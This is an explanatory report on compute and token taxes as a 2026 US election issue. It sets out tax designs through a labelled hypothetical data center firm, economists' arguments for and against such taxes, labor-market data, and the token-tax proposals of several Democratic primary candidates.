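# Compute taxation as a US election campaign issue in 2026

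## What is a compute tax, and what was predicted in May 2026?

A compute tax is a tax on the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its supporters mostly want it either to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI took over paid work, or to slow that takeover. In May 2026, six months before the US midterm elections, the Wall Street Journal reported that the idea had spread well beyond the small circle of economists and technologists who had discussed it for years. By then, people also used "compute tax" loosely for several taxes that fall on different companies and charge them very different amounts.

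### Where a tax can attach

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power, which comes mostly from specialized chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). An AI company needs these chips to train a model on large amounts of data. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the company also needs them every time a user submits a query. Data centers house thousands of these chips and need electricity to run them and water to cool them. AI companies measure a model's input and output in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data, each roughly a word or part of one. They usually bill customers by the million tokens.

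A tax has a base (what the government measures), a taxpayer (whoever is legally liable) and a rate, which can be a fixed sum per unit or a percentage of a price. An invented company shows how much these choices matter. Larkspur owns a data center with 12,000 AI chips. In a year, the chips run for about 100 million chip-hours and use 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, including cooling. Larkspur's customers buy 100 trillion tokens at $10 per million, so its sales are $1 billion.

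| Tax | Base | Who owes it | Rate | Larkspur's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chip-hours | Data center operator | 10 cents per chip-hour | $10 million |
| Token tax | Tokens sold | AI company | 10 cents per million tokens | $10 million |
| AI revenue tax | Sales of AI products | AI company | 3% | $30 million |
| Data center tax | Electricity | Data center operator | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $2 million |

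The first two rates are made up. The 3% matches a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The 1 cent comes from a House bill for data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes the bill. Larkspur owes all four taxes only because it owns its building. If it rented its chips, the landlord would owe the compute tax and the data center tax, and would presumably try to recover them in the rent.

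A compute tax can also fall on equipment. At $30,000 a chip, Larkspur's hardware cost $360 million, so a 3% tax on the purchase would collect $10.8 million once. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) distinguishes a tax on the stock of chips and data centers from a tax on the flow of tokens and services they produce. He also asks how a statute would define taxable compute, which would surely include a GPU training a language model but might not include the same GPU rendering a video game.

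The revenue from a token tax depends heavily on which buyers are taxed. In *Position*, a paper urging research on the subject, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) define the tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. In their example, a 10% tax on $1 worth of tokens yields 10 cents. They would exempt sales from one business to another, as would Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *The future of tax policy*, because a tax on business purchases accumulates along the supply chain. If consumers account for a quarter of Larkspur's sales, a 10% tax with this exemption raises $25 million.

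Tom Steyer, a Democrat who ran for governor of California in 2026, proposed a token tax that was roughly the reverse of the economists' and would cover none of the same sales. A Steyer spokesperson said the tax would fall on "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). At the same 10% rate, Larkspur would owe up to $75 million.

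Rates that sound small can also mislead. Steyer proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent" on every unit of data but did not specify the rate. If the unit is a token, a tax of a thousandth of a cent per token would cost Larkspur $1 billion, which is everything it earns.

An AI revenue tax avoids the counting problem, since companies already record their sales. It also reaches companies that make no profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. If Larkspur spent $1.2 billion to earn its $1 billion, it would owe no income tax for the year but would owe $30 million under a 3% revenue tax.

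A data center tax can be based on electricity use, the operator's receipts, or the value of the equipment inside. A white paper that Senator Ron Wyden's committee staff published in August 2026 uses receipts. Electricity use is easy to measure because the utility already meters it, but Faivre and Cen note that it is harder to separate the power used for AI from the power used for everything else a data center does.

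### What happens to the bill in the second year

A change in technology can affect the four taxes differently. If Larkspur's engineers find a way to produce the same tokens with half the computing, the compute tax falls to $5 million and the electricity tax to $1 million, while the token tax and the revenue tax stay the same. Irwin and colleagues use a similar case to argue that tokens track the work AI displaces better than computing operations do, because customers still get the same output and the people who used to do that work are just as displaced.

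The token tax, by contrast, is vulnerable to falling prices. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the critic Dave Friedman's observation that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, Larkspur's price would drop from $10 per million tokens to 5 cents in a year, and a fixed tax of 10 cents per million would then be twice the price. A percentage rate avoids this problem but makes the token tax close to a sales tax.

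The company can also change what counts as a token. Each model splits text by its own method, so the same sentence can yield different token counts on different models and in different languages, as Irwin and colleagues concede. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and wrote a token tax bill, wants to guard against this. He argued in an op-ed that the tax should measure both the number of tokens and the computing power behind them, which would make it part token tax and part compute tax.

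All of these except the revenue tax are clearly excise taxes, meaning taxes on a particular good, service or activity. "AI tax" is a broader term that covers these four and other proposals. A windfall tax would take only unusually high profits. Some plans would have AI companies give shares to a public wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund whose returns the government spends on the public or pays out to it. Others would end bonus depreciation, a tax break that data centers now get. It lets Larkspur deduct the whole $360 million cost of its chips in the year it buys them. Without it, the company would spread the deduction over several years and owe any income tax sooner. Ramzanali counts 34 options, including taxes on layoffs and on robotaxis.

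The company that owes a compute tax may not be the one that bears its cost in the end. It can cut back on the taxed activity, switch to something else, or raise its prices. If Larkspur raises its prices, the accountants and hospitals that buy from it may end up paying the tax.

### From robots to tokens

Press reports and critics trace the compute tax to Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft. In a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, Gates compared a robot with a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year. The government taxes the worker's income, and Gates thought it should tax a robot that does the same job "at a similar level" (quoted in Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). According to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, the aim was to slow the spread of automation for a while and to pay for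 other kinds of employment.

Legal scholars and economists turned the remark into proposals. Some would have imposed a charge when automation led to layoffs, and others would have denied companies a deduction for the machines. Both aimed to make the tax code neutral between a worker and a machine that does the same job. The difficulty was always defining what to tax. "What counts as one robot?" Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked Bloomberg Government in 2026, and he had the same doubt about tokens. But AI use is easier to measure, because sellers already count tokens to bill customers. That is probably the main reason the proposals moved from robots to tokens and chips.

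Andrew Yang brought the fear of automation into electoral politics when he ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every adult. He lost but continued to link automation to basic income, and by 2026 he was arguing for a tax on AI, with the proceeds paid directly to the public.

Amodei brought the phrase "token tax" to a general audience in 2025. That May, he told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. As The Decoder summarized it, his remedy was a "token tax" that would give the state 3% of the revenue from model use. This would tax AI revenue rather than tokens, and the name has caused confusion ever since. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed an actual charge per token.

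In academic work from January 2026, Korinek and Lockwood sorted the proposals by whether they tax consumption or productive equipment. They accepted token taxes on final users but rejected compute taxes. They also noted that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, which is why the debate is urgent.

### What the Journal reported

The Journal's article appeared on May 6, 2026. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's notice gives its title as *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026). According to the summary in PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), the article described two versions of a levy on processing power. Companies that operate data centers would pay the first, and businesses and consumers would pay the second according to the tokens they used. The second is more exactly a token tax, but others followed the Journal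 in calling it a compute tax. *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a critique from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, goes further and assumes that a government taxing computing resources would most likely measure them in tokens.

Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, said that half a year earlier the tax was discussed only in very select circles, but "it really has become much more mainstream in the last three months". Other outlets repeated his remark. Yang told the paper that AI was "going to gut white-collar employment" (Moneywise, *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’*). Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT, called the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", which Cato Institute (2026) quotes and disputes. Pascual Restrepo of Yale objected to raising the cost of useful applications, and Erik Brynjolfsson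 of Stanford preferred to fix the existing tax code's bias against employing people.

The article's forecast for the election was modest. According to PYMNTS, economists told the Journal that politicians would face growing pressure to offer concrete responses to anxiety about jobs. It remained open whether the response would be a compute tax, a change to existing taxes or something else. Economists also expected the discussion to intensify before the next election cycle, according to another summary, Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*.

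Neither summary attributes to anyone the much stronger forecast that voters would demand the tax and candidates would run on it. Korinek, the economist best known for analyzing the idea, was describing who had begun to talk about it, chiefly economists, investors and policy advocates. He was not recommending it. He and Lockwood had advised against compute taxes four months earlier, and Albrecht quotes him as saying that one "would raise a little bit of money" without much effect.

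A similar prediction about token taxes circulated in early June. In *The White House Is Now Hoarding AI Tokens*, an article for the investor site 24/7 Wall St., Ehsan reports that the hosts of the podcast The AI Daily Brief expected token taxes to soon become "a policy conversation", which is a prediction about discussion rather than votes. Ehsan paraphrases the hosts and does not name the episode, so the article is weak evidence of what they said.

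### How to tell whether the forecast came true

On November 3, 2026, Americans would elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, with control of both chambers at stake. Thirty-six states would elect governors the same day.

If taxing compute had become a mainstream demand by then, there should be evidence of it in four places. The most direct is the platforms of nominees, the candidates a party put before voters in November. A candidate who proposed a token tax but lost the primary shows that the idea exists within the party, and perhaps that it did not help much. Support from party organizations is harder to win, because a national committee or a state platform has to speak for members who disagree.

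Advertising is the most informative of the four. Airtime is expensive, so campaigns reserve it for what they think will move votes, whereas a policy page on a website costs them almost nothing. Bills are the easiest to count, but also the easiest to overrate, because a single member of Congress can introduce one. A committee vote or passage by a chamber means far more. On May 18, twelve days after the Journal's article, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had yet formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress.

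The answer may well differ from tax to tax. A candidate who wants data centers to pay more for electricity does not necessarily support a tax on tokens, and counting the two together would make the compute tax look more popular than it was.

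## Is taxing AI computing a sound answer to job losses and concentrated wealth?

Most economists who have written about a compute tax think it is a poor way to raise money, at least while people still do most of the work. They disagree more about the worry that motivates it. The case for the tax starts from where the federal government gets its revenue, and that part is fairly solid.

### Where federal revenue comes from

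Korinek and Lockwood add two taxes to estimate that three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total. Individual income taxes bring in about 49%, and only a fifth of that comes from business and investment income. The rest includes tax on retirement income as well as wages, so three quarters is probably a little high. Wenger (2026) puts the share at two thirds in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a research brief from the think tank RAND. Corporate taxes bring in far less. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects them to raise $404 billion in 2026, compared with $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes, Bloomberg Government reported.

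Suppose one of Larkspur's customers, an accounting firm, replaces a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 with an AI service that costs $40,000. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026) cites a Treasury estimate that income and payroll taxes take an average of 17% of labor income. At that rate, the bookkeeper's pay would yield $10,200 in tax. If the whole $60,000 became corporate profit and the company paid the statutory 21% on it, the Treasury would collect more, $12,600.

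In practice the government may collect much less. The $40,000 goes to Larkspur, which owes no income tax in a year when it loses money. The accounting firm may use the other $20,000 to cut its prices, and households owe no federal tax on what they save. Profitable technology companies also pay well under 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. So the argument depends less on how much revenue comes from wages than on how lightly the income that replaces them is taxed. Wenger adds that the revenue loss depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether firms charge monopoly prices for AI. Monopoly prices presumably matter because they keep the savings in corporate profits, which the government can tax, while competition passes the savings on to customers.

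Economic growth helps offset the tax revenue lost when labor's share of income falls. According to *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, labor's share is about 57% and would have to drop 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Labor's share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

Even a drastic forecast does not clearly reach that threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Spread evenly, that is a little under 4 points a year, and by the end the economy is growing 15% a year. At those rates, a $100 economy that pays $60 in wages would become, a year later, a $115 economy that pays about $64. Total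 wages can therefore rise while labor's share falls sharply, although nearly one in five cognitive workers in this scenario has no job.

CBO expects federal debt to climb from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Tax Policy Center economists Gordon and Patel, cites projections by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points in every scenario. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to owners of capital. But that scenario also assumes twice as much extra productivity growth as the others, so it does not show that moving income from wages to capital helps the budget by itself, and it is weaker evidence against the revenue argument than it appears.

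### Payroll taxes and a negative tax rate

Supporters also argue that the tax code rewards companies for automating. An employer owes payroll tax on a worker but not on software, a saving that Casar, who supports a token tax, calls "functionally a tax break". Erik Brynjolfsson similarly points out that a company with 1,000 workers pays more total tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines, but he would correct that disparity before adding a new tax on the machines.

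The best-known estimate of the imbalance predates the AI boom. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5–33.5%, and the rate on software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. More generous depreciation rules accounted for about half of the decline. They calculated that the best rates would be 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital, and that these would raise employment by 4.02%. These results are sensitive to the model. The conference draft had put the employment gain at 6.5%, according to Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020).

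Acemoglu and colleagues want to discourage only what they call "so-so automation", which displaces a worker while barely improving productivity. Suppose the AI service that replaces the bookkeeper costs $59,000 instead of $40,000. The accounting firm saves only $1,000, but if the bookkeeper finds no other job, the Treasury loses $10,200 a year. They propose an automation tax of about 10%, so that firms automate a task only when doing so cuts its cost by more than that. The firm would then turn down the $59,000 service but still buy the $40,000 one. They estimate that this tax would raise employment by 1.14%.

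None of this supports taxing chips. An automation tax applies only to machines in tasks where people have the advantage, while a compute tax applies to every task a chip performs. The best combination of an automation tax and a capital tax that the three economists found would cut the capital tax from 10% to 8.39%.

The tax treatment of equipment has become more generous since they wrote. The full first-year deduction from 2017 began to phase out in 2023, but the 2025 tax law restored it permanently, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel put the effective tax rate on computer equipment at minus 46% in a newer estimate, which Pomerleau (2026) discusses in *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)*.

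A simple case shows how an effective tax rate can be negative. A company borrows $100 at 10% interest to buy chips that earn exactly $110 a year later and are then worthless, so the project breaks even before tax. Deducting the $100 at once saves the company $21 in tax. A year later it owes $23.10 on the $110, which is the $21 plus a year's interest, so the effective rate up to this point is zero. But the company also deducts the $10 of interest on its loan, which saves another $2.10 and makes the project profitable after tax. Negative rates of this kind describe investments that barely break even, and do not mean that the Treasury refunds 46% of an AI company's profits.

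Michel replies that companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, so an immediate deduction for machines is equal treatment. That is a fair defense of a zero rate, but not of a negative one. He also argues that workers bear the payroll tax through lower pay. If abolishing the employer's share would raise the bookkeeper's wage by the same amount, she costs the firm the same with or without the tax, so the tax gives the firm no reason to replace her. This is a strong answer to Casar in the long run, but a weaker one where wages cannot adjust, such as under a union contract or near the minimum wage.

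### Revenue before profits

The remaining argument for a tax on AI use is that it would raise money sooner than a tax on profits. A token tax or a revenue tax collects money from the first sale, while a profits tax can stay low for years, even after a company becomes profitable, because the company may deduct earlier losses. If Larkspur loses $200 million this year and makes a $200 million profit next year, the old loss cancels most of the new taxable profit. The delay matters if layoffs come before the profits, since unemployed people need support at once. Gordon and Patel, who oppose a special tax on AI, concede that substantial revenue from a windfall profits tax may be years away.

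However, a company that is losing money would most likely pass the tax on to its customers. A usage tax is therefore a weak way to reduce concentrated wealth. The fortunes that AI has created are mostly in shares, and a tax passed on to customers reduces them only if it lowers the value of those shares.

### A tax on what other firms buy

Economists' main objection comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result on production efficiency. If a government can tax what consumers buy, it should not tax what firms buy from one another. Taxing business inputs distorts how firms produce things, and the government could raise the same money without that distortion by taxing the final product.

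One problem is that the same AI can be taxed more than once. Suppose a software company buys $100 of AI from Larkspur, adds $100 of its own work and sells a household a tax-preparation tool that also counts as an AI service. If both companies pass on the tax in full, the household pays it twice on Larkspur's $100 of AI.

| | No tax | 10% on every AI sale | 10% on the final sale only |
|---|---|---|---|
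| Software company pays Larkspur | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| Household pays software company | $200 | $231 | $220 |
| Government collects | $0 | $31 | $20 |

A 10% tax on every sale adds up to 15.5% of the untaxed price. If the software company merged with Larkspur, there would be no first sale to tax and the total tax would drop to $20, so the law would also give companies a reason to merge.

Albrecht's claim that a compute tax compounds in the same way is only partly right. A tax on Larkspur's chip-hours applies once, and $10 of tax stays $10 as companies pass it down the chain, unless they set their prices as a percentage over cost. Compounding is mainly a problem for taxes on tokens and AI services, which several companies in a chain may sell to each other.

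A tax charged only once can still cause waste. Suppose the accounting firm can check a client's books with $100 of AI or $105 of a clerk's time. A 10% tax raises the AI's price to $110, so the firm uses the clerk. The job now takes $105 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing. If the 10% applied to the accounting firm's bill instead, the firm would use the AI and the government would collect the tax.

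Supporters of the tax can fairly object that the theory counts the clerk's job as waste. The result assumes that the rest of the tax system is well designed and that the clerk can find equally useful work. Acemoglu and colleagues accept the result under those assumptions but show that it fails when taxes on labor are too high. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a related argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that when compensating the people who lose from a technology is costly, a government can do better by discouraging technologies that replace workers and encouraging ones that help them. Korinek and Lockwood think similar reasoning applies to compute and token taxes. But it no longer holds once AI has severely devalued human labor, which is the situation supporters fear most.

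### Moving the chips

Computing can move more easily than most industries. Albrecht expects a US-only tax to push AI training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. ITIF reports that AI companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico, but it attributes this to American officials' resistance to data centers. The example shows that companies will move, but not how high a tax would have to be to make them leave.

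The strength of the objection depends on which tax the government chooses. Larkspur's hypothetical $10 million compute tax is 1% of its sales, so it would probably not determine where the company builds, but a tax high enough to slow automation might. If the government could make foreign sellers pay, a token tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid, because Larkspur would owe it even with its chips in the United Arab Emirates. But a company could still avoid the token tax by downloading a free model and running it on its own chips, because it would not be buying tokens.

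Capital mobility also affects who bears the tax. Albrecht and Michel argue that if investors can move their money elsewhere, they will, leaving workers with fewer tools and lower earnings. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dispute that this would hold in a world with advanced AI and robotics, according to a New York Times column excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*.

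The answer depends on whether AI helps workers or competes with them. If AI helps a bookkeeper do more, taxing it reduces what she can earn. If an AI service can do her whole job for $40,000, she cannot charge much more than that, and a tax that raises the service's price to $44,000 lets her charge more. Both cases probably exist already in different occupations, and a tax on computing cannot be right for both.

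### The same rate for drug discovery and layoffs

Pascual Restrepo has a simpler objection, which is that the tax would make computing more expensive for medical research and fraud detection as well as for replacing staff. "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" he asked the Wall Street Journal. His objection carries some weight because he cowrote the paper on excessive automation.

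Economists usually justify taxing a harmful activity by the damage it does to others, and they set the rate to match. Cigarette taxes fit this well because nearly every cigarette does some harm. Reason Foundation objects that the same isn't true of computing. Albrecht adds that if one company's use of AI makes the technology cheaper and better for everyone else, the same principle could call for a subsidy. He is skeptical of claims about such benefits, however, and does not recommend a subsidy.

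Congress could exempt good uses, but it would then have to define them, and every exemption would attract lobbyists. It could instead tax layoffs directly, an option Ramzanali lists, but a company could avoid much of that tax by not replacing people who leave or by not hiring in the first place. Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax has to match a specific harm, and no proposal does this neatly for jobs. Supporters can still argue that slowing AI adoption, even crudely, gives workers time to adjust, and that the government can spend the revenue on those who lose their jobs.

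### Raising money or slowing AI

The aims of raising revenue and slowing AI conflict with each other. Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027. If a 10% tax on that spending reduced it by only 2%, the tax would raise about $137 billion and barely slow AI down. If the tax cut spending in half, it would slow AI a great deal but raise only $70 billion, and the country would give up some of the growth that AI could bring. Gordon and Patel find this conflict in the design of each leading proposal.

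Supporters who want to slow AI should hope the tax reduces computing, but that would leave less revenue for supporters who want to rebuild the tax base. A tax can do some of both, as cigarette taxes discourage smoking and still raise money, but a campaign that promises both a large fund for workers and substantially fewer layoffs is promising too much.

Critics understate how much the tax would raise. Michel objects that even a 100% tax on AI spending would not cover the federal deficit, but neither does the corporate income tax. The $137 billion would be about a third of what that tax brings in, but only about $500 a year for each American adult. Andrew Yang promised $1,000 a month in the 2020 campaign. Korinek's judgment that a compute tax would not make a significant difference seems right for a basic income but too harsh for a retraining program.

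### Taxing the user or the machine

Korinek and Lockwood prefer different taxes depending on how far AI has advanced. In the first of two stages, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so they favor taxing people's consumption. In the New York Times column, Lockwood gives the example that someone who asks ChatGPT for a love letter should pay tax, but someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign should not. In their shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood write that taxing chips at this stage would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

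In the second, hypothetical stage, AI systems would run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly all their earnings in more data centers and power plants. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and the government would have to tax computing equipment directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut each year, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at around 4%. On $100 trillion of such capital, the tax would be $4 trillion a year.

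Critics of the compute tax often quote the line about steel, but Korinek and Lockwood are less absolute in the full paper. They call compute taxes "a secondary option" in the first stage if something limits the government's ability to tax consumption. The United States fits that condition fairly well, since it has no national value-added tax (a tax on sales at each stage of production, with credit for tax already paid) and little support for one. The paper also focuses on raising revenue and mostly leaves aside taxes meant to steer technology.

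Their preferred version exempts businesses, which protects productivity but means that an accounting firm pays no tax on the AI service that replaced its bookkeeper. A token tax on households can help pay for unemployment benefits, but it gives employers no reason to keep workers.

Korinek is also an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. According to the article's disclosure, the company had no input into the analysis.

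### Other ways to tax the same gains

Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily, wherever it comes from. Their options include higher rates on capital gains and an end to "step-up in basis", the rule that frees heirs from tax on gains that built up before they inherited. This approach addresses concentrated wealth most directly, because it taxes the rise in value of founders' and investors' shares. In the scenario where AI's gains go to capital owners, taxing those gains at ordinary income rates would bring federal debt below its present share of GDP. But Congress has refused such changes before. "We've been through that thicket a million times", Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government. Owners also usually owe no tax on gains until they sell.

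Higher corporate taxes could raise more than most versions of an AI tax. Kimberly Clausing's package, with a 30% rate and a stronger minimum tax on multinationals, could bring in over $400 billion a year by 2035, according to Brookings' *Taking on tax*. *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law* (Gale, Looney and Patel, 2026) proposes a 25% rate, an immediate deduction for all investment and no deduction for interest.

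Their design would leave ordinary investment alone and tax exceptional profits. If the $100 of chips from the earlier example earned $150 instead of $110, the company would save $25 in tax when it bought them and pay $37.50 when the money came in. After a year's interest on the $25, the government would be $10 ahead, a quarter of the $40 that the chips earned beyond breaking even. If the chips earned only $110, the company would owe nothing on balance, whereas a compute tax would be the same in both cases.

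Many public finance economists prefer a broad consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, a person with $1 million in savings can buy only $800,000 worth of goods, just as if the government had taken 20% of the money. The poor spend a larger share of their income than the rich, so a flat rate takes a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each household's income minus its net savings, at rates that rise with the amount. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, but Bloomberg Government expects that a new consumption tax would be unpopular in the United States.

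The government could also stop favoring AI investment before it starts penalizing it. Corporate tax payments fell in 2026 while profits rose sharply. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) attributes much of the fall to AI spending that qualifies for the 2025 tax breaks. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes how the code subsidizes borrowing for data centers and warns that this raises financial risks. Acemoglu made a similar case against bonus depreciation in 2020, arguing that ending it would remove an artificial reason to automate while still leaving the decision to companies.

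Some of these breaks are easier to defend than others. Michel (2026) argues in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* that a sales tax exemption open to all business inputs is neutral. This follows from the same production-efficiency result that counts against a compute tax, so critics of the tax can consistently defend the exemption. The result doesn't support an exemption that only data centers receive. The deduction for interest on equipment that a company has already written off looks like the strongest candidate for repeal, since ending it would remove the subsidy without taxing the use of AI.

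### What the job figures show

Most of these arguments assume that AI is displacing workers on a large scale or soon will. National figures for late 2026 do not show large-scale displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and employers shed a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a labor force of roughly 170 million.

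The layoff count could be too high or too low because it relies on companies' own explanations. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may not mention AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised because software was doing the work. The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work or people who took a worse-paid job.

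Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from that number would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs are a running total over three and a half years, while the construction figure compares employment with its trend. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished.

Studies of particular groups of workers find larger changes in employment than the national totals show, but not all in the same direction. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer openings for beginners would produce that pattern even without layoffs. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that companies that adopted AI tended to employ more people overall, perhaps partly because growing companies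 adopt it sooner.

Labor's share of income is the most important figure for the tax argument, but whether it has fallen depends on the measure. Acemoglu and colleagues report a fall from 63% to 56% in private nonfarm business between 1980 and 2017. Michel uses the whole economy's income after taxes and depreciation and finds labor's share close to its long-run average of 69%. Subtracting depreciation matters because money that only replaces worn-out machines doesn't make anyone richer. ITIF attributes the decline in the usual measure to housing and self-employment income, not to machines. This counts against the claim that automation has already eroded the tax base.

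Forecasts of automation's effect on jobs also differ. ITIF cites an estimate that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. Wenger cites one that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work, with the heaviest losses among lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. These workers pay a large share of federal income tax, so if they moved to lower-paid work, revenue could fall well before the unemployment rate looked alarming.

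## Which candidates ran on a token tax in the 2026 primaries?

Three prominent Democrats proposed a token tax during the 2026 primaries, and none made it to the November ballot. Tom Steyer ran for governor of California, Alex Bores for a US House seat in Manhattan, and Mallory McMorrow for the US Senate in Michigan. Steyer and Bores announced the tax before the Journal's May 6 article, so they did not get the idea from it. All three offered the tax as an answer to job losses, but they differed on whom to tax, when to start and how to spend the money.

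| | Steyer | Bores | McMorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 4 | April 20 | Late May |
| Taxed activity | Business use of AI | Commercial use of AI | Companies' use of AI, plus a levy on those that automate jobs away |
| Rate | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data | "Modest" | None reported |
| Use of the money | State wealth fund, jobs, training | Cash payments, training, AI oversight | Apprenticeships, food aid, Medicaid |
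| Condition | Approval by California voters | Signs that AI is displacing workers | None reported |
| Primary | June 2 | June 23 | August 4 |

### Steyer and Becerra in California

Steyer made his fortune with the hedge fund Farallon Capital and later became a climate activist. *Tom Steyer's tech and AI plan* (DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger, 2026) describes him as the first front-runner for governor to offer details on AI. In his campaign's *Tom's AI Plan* (2026), he promised to ask voters to approve a state investment fund, the Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund, and to finance it with a "token tax on business AI use". The plan does not specify a rate for the tax. The fund would pay dividends directly to Californians, finance education and training, and invest in the state's economy.

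Steyer cited as a precedent Dario Amodei's proposal to share a percentage of AI revenue with ordinary people. By the end of March, however, Steyer's website described a charge based on quantity, "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed by Big Tech", according to Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens*. At a town hall in San Diego on March 31, he told about 100 people that some leaders of the biggest AI companies thought his proposal was fair. Amodei's support for sharing revenue would not necessarily extend to a charge per token.

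Almost any token tax could fit the phrase "a fraction of a cent". To collect the 3% of sales that Amodei suggested, California would have to charge Larkspur 30 cents per million tokens, or 0.00003 cents per token. Steyer said in San Diego that the details would have to be negotiated, but Gizmodo notes that he did not say whether he meant with legislators or with the AI companies.

His campaign was also inconsistent about who would pay. The March press release, *Steyer Unveils AI Plan to Lead the Future, Protect Working Families*, reproduces a news report that businesses would be taxed on their AI use. The May release, *Tom Steyer Unveils "A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era" Plan*, describes a charge on data "processed by large AI companies". An accounting firm in Fresno that buys AI from Larkspur would owe the tax under the first version. Under the second, Larkspur would owe it and would probably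 raise its prices, so the firm might pay either way.

The choice matters more for a state than for the federal government. If California taxed businesses in the state for using AI, the tax would not reach Larkspur's customers in Texas. If it taxed everything Larkspur processes in California, the tax would reach those customers too, but Larkspur would have a reason to move its computers out of the state. The second version would also tax households' questions to chatbots unless the law exempted them, and Steyer's spokesperson had said consumers would not pay.

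In May, Steyer made the tax part of a larger pledge, in *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), that every Californian "impacted by AI" could still get a good-paying job with benefits. He cited AI-related layoffs at HP, IBM and Bank of America, and an MIT estimate that existing AI could replace 12% of the US workforce. The estimate measures AI's technical capability rather than expected layoffs. On May 6, the day the Journal's article appeared, he wrote in a post reproduced by Common Dreams that Californians "need to share in the wealth AI creates".

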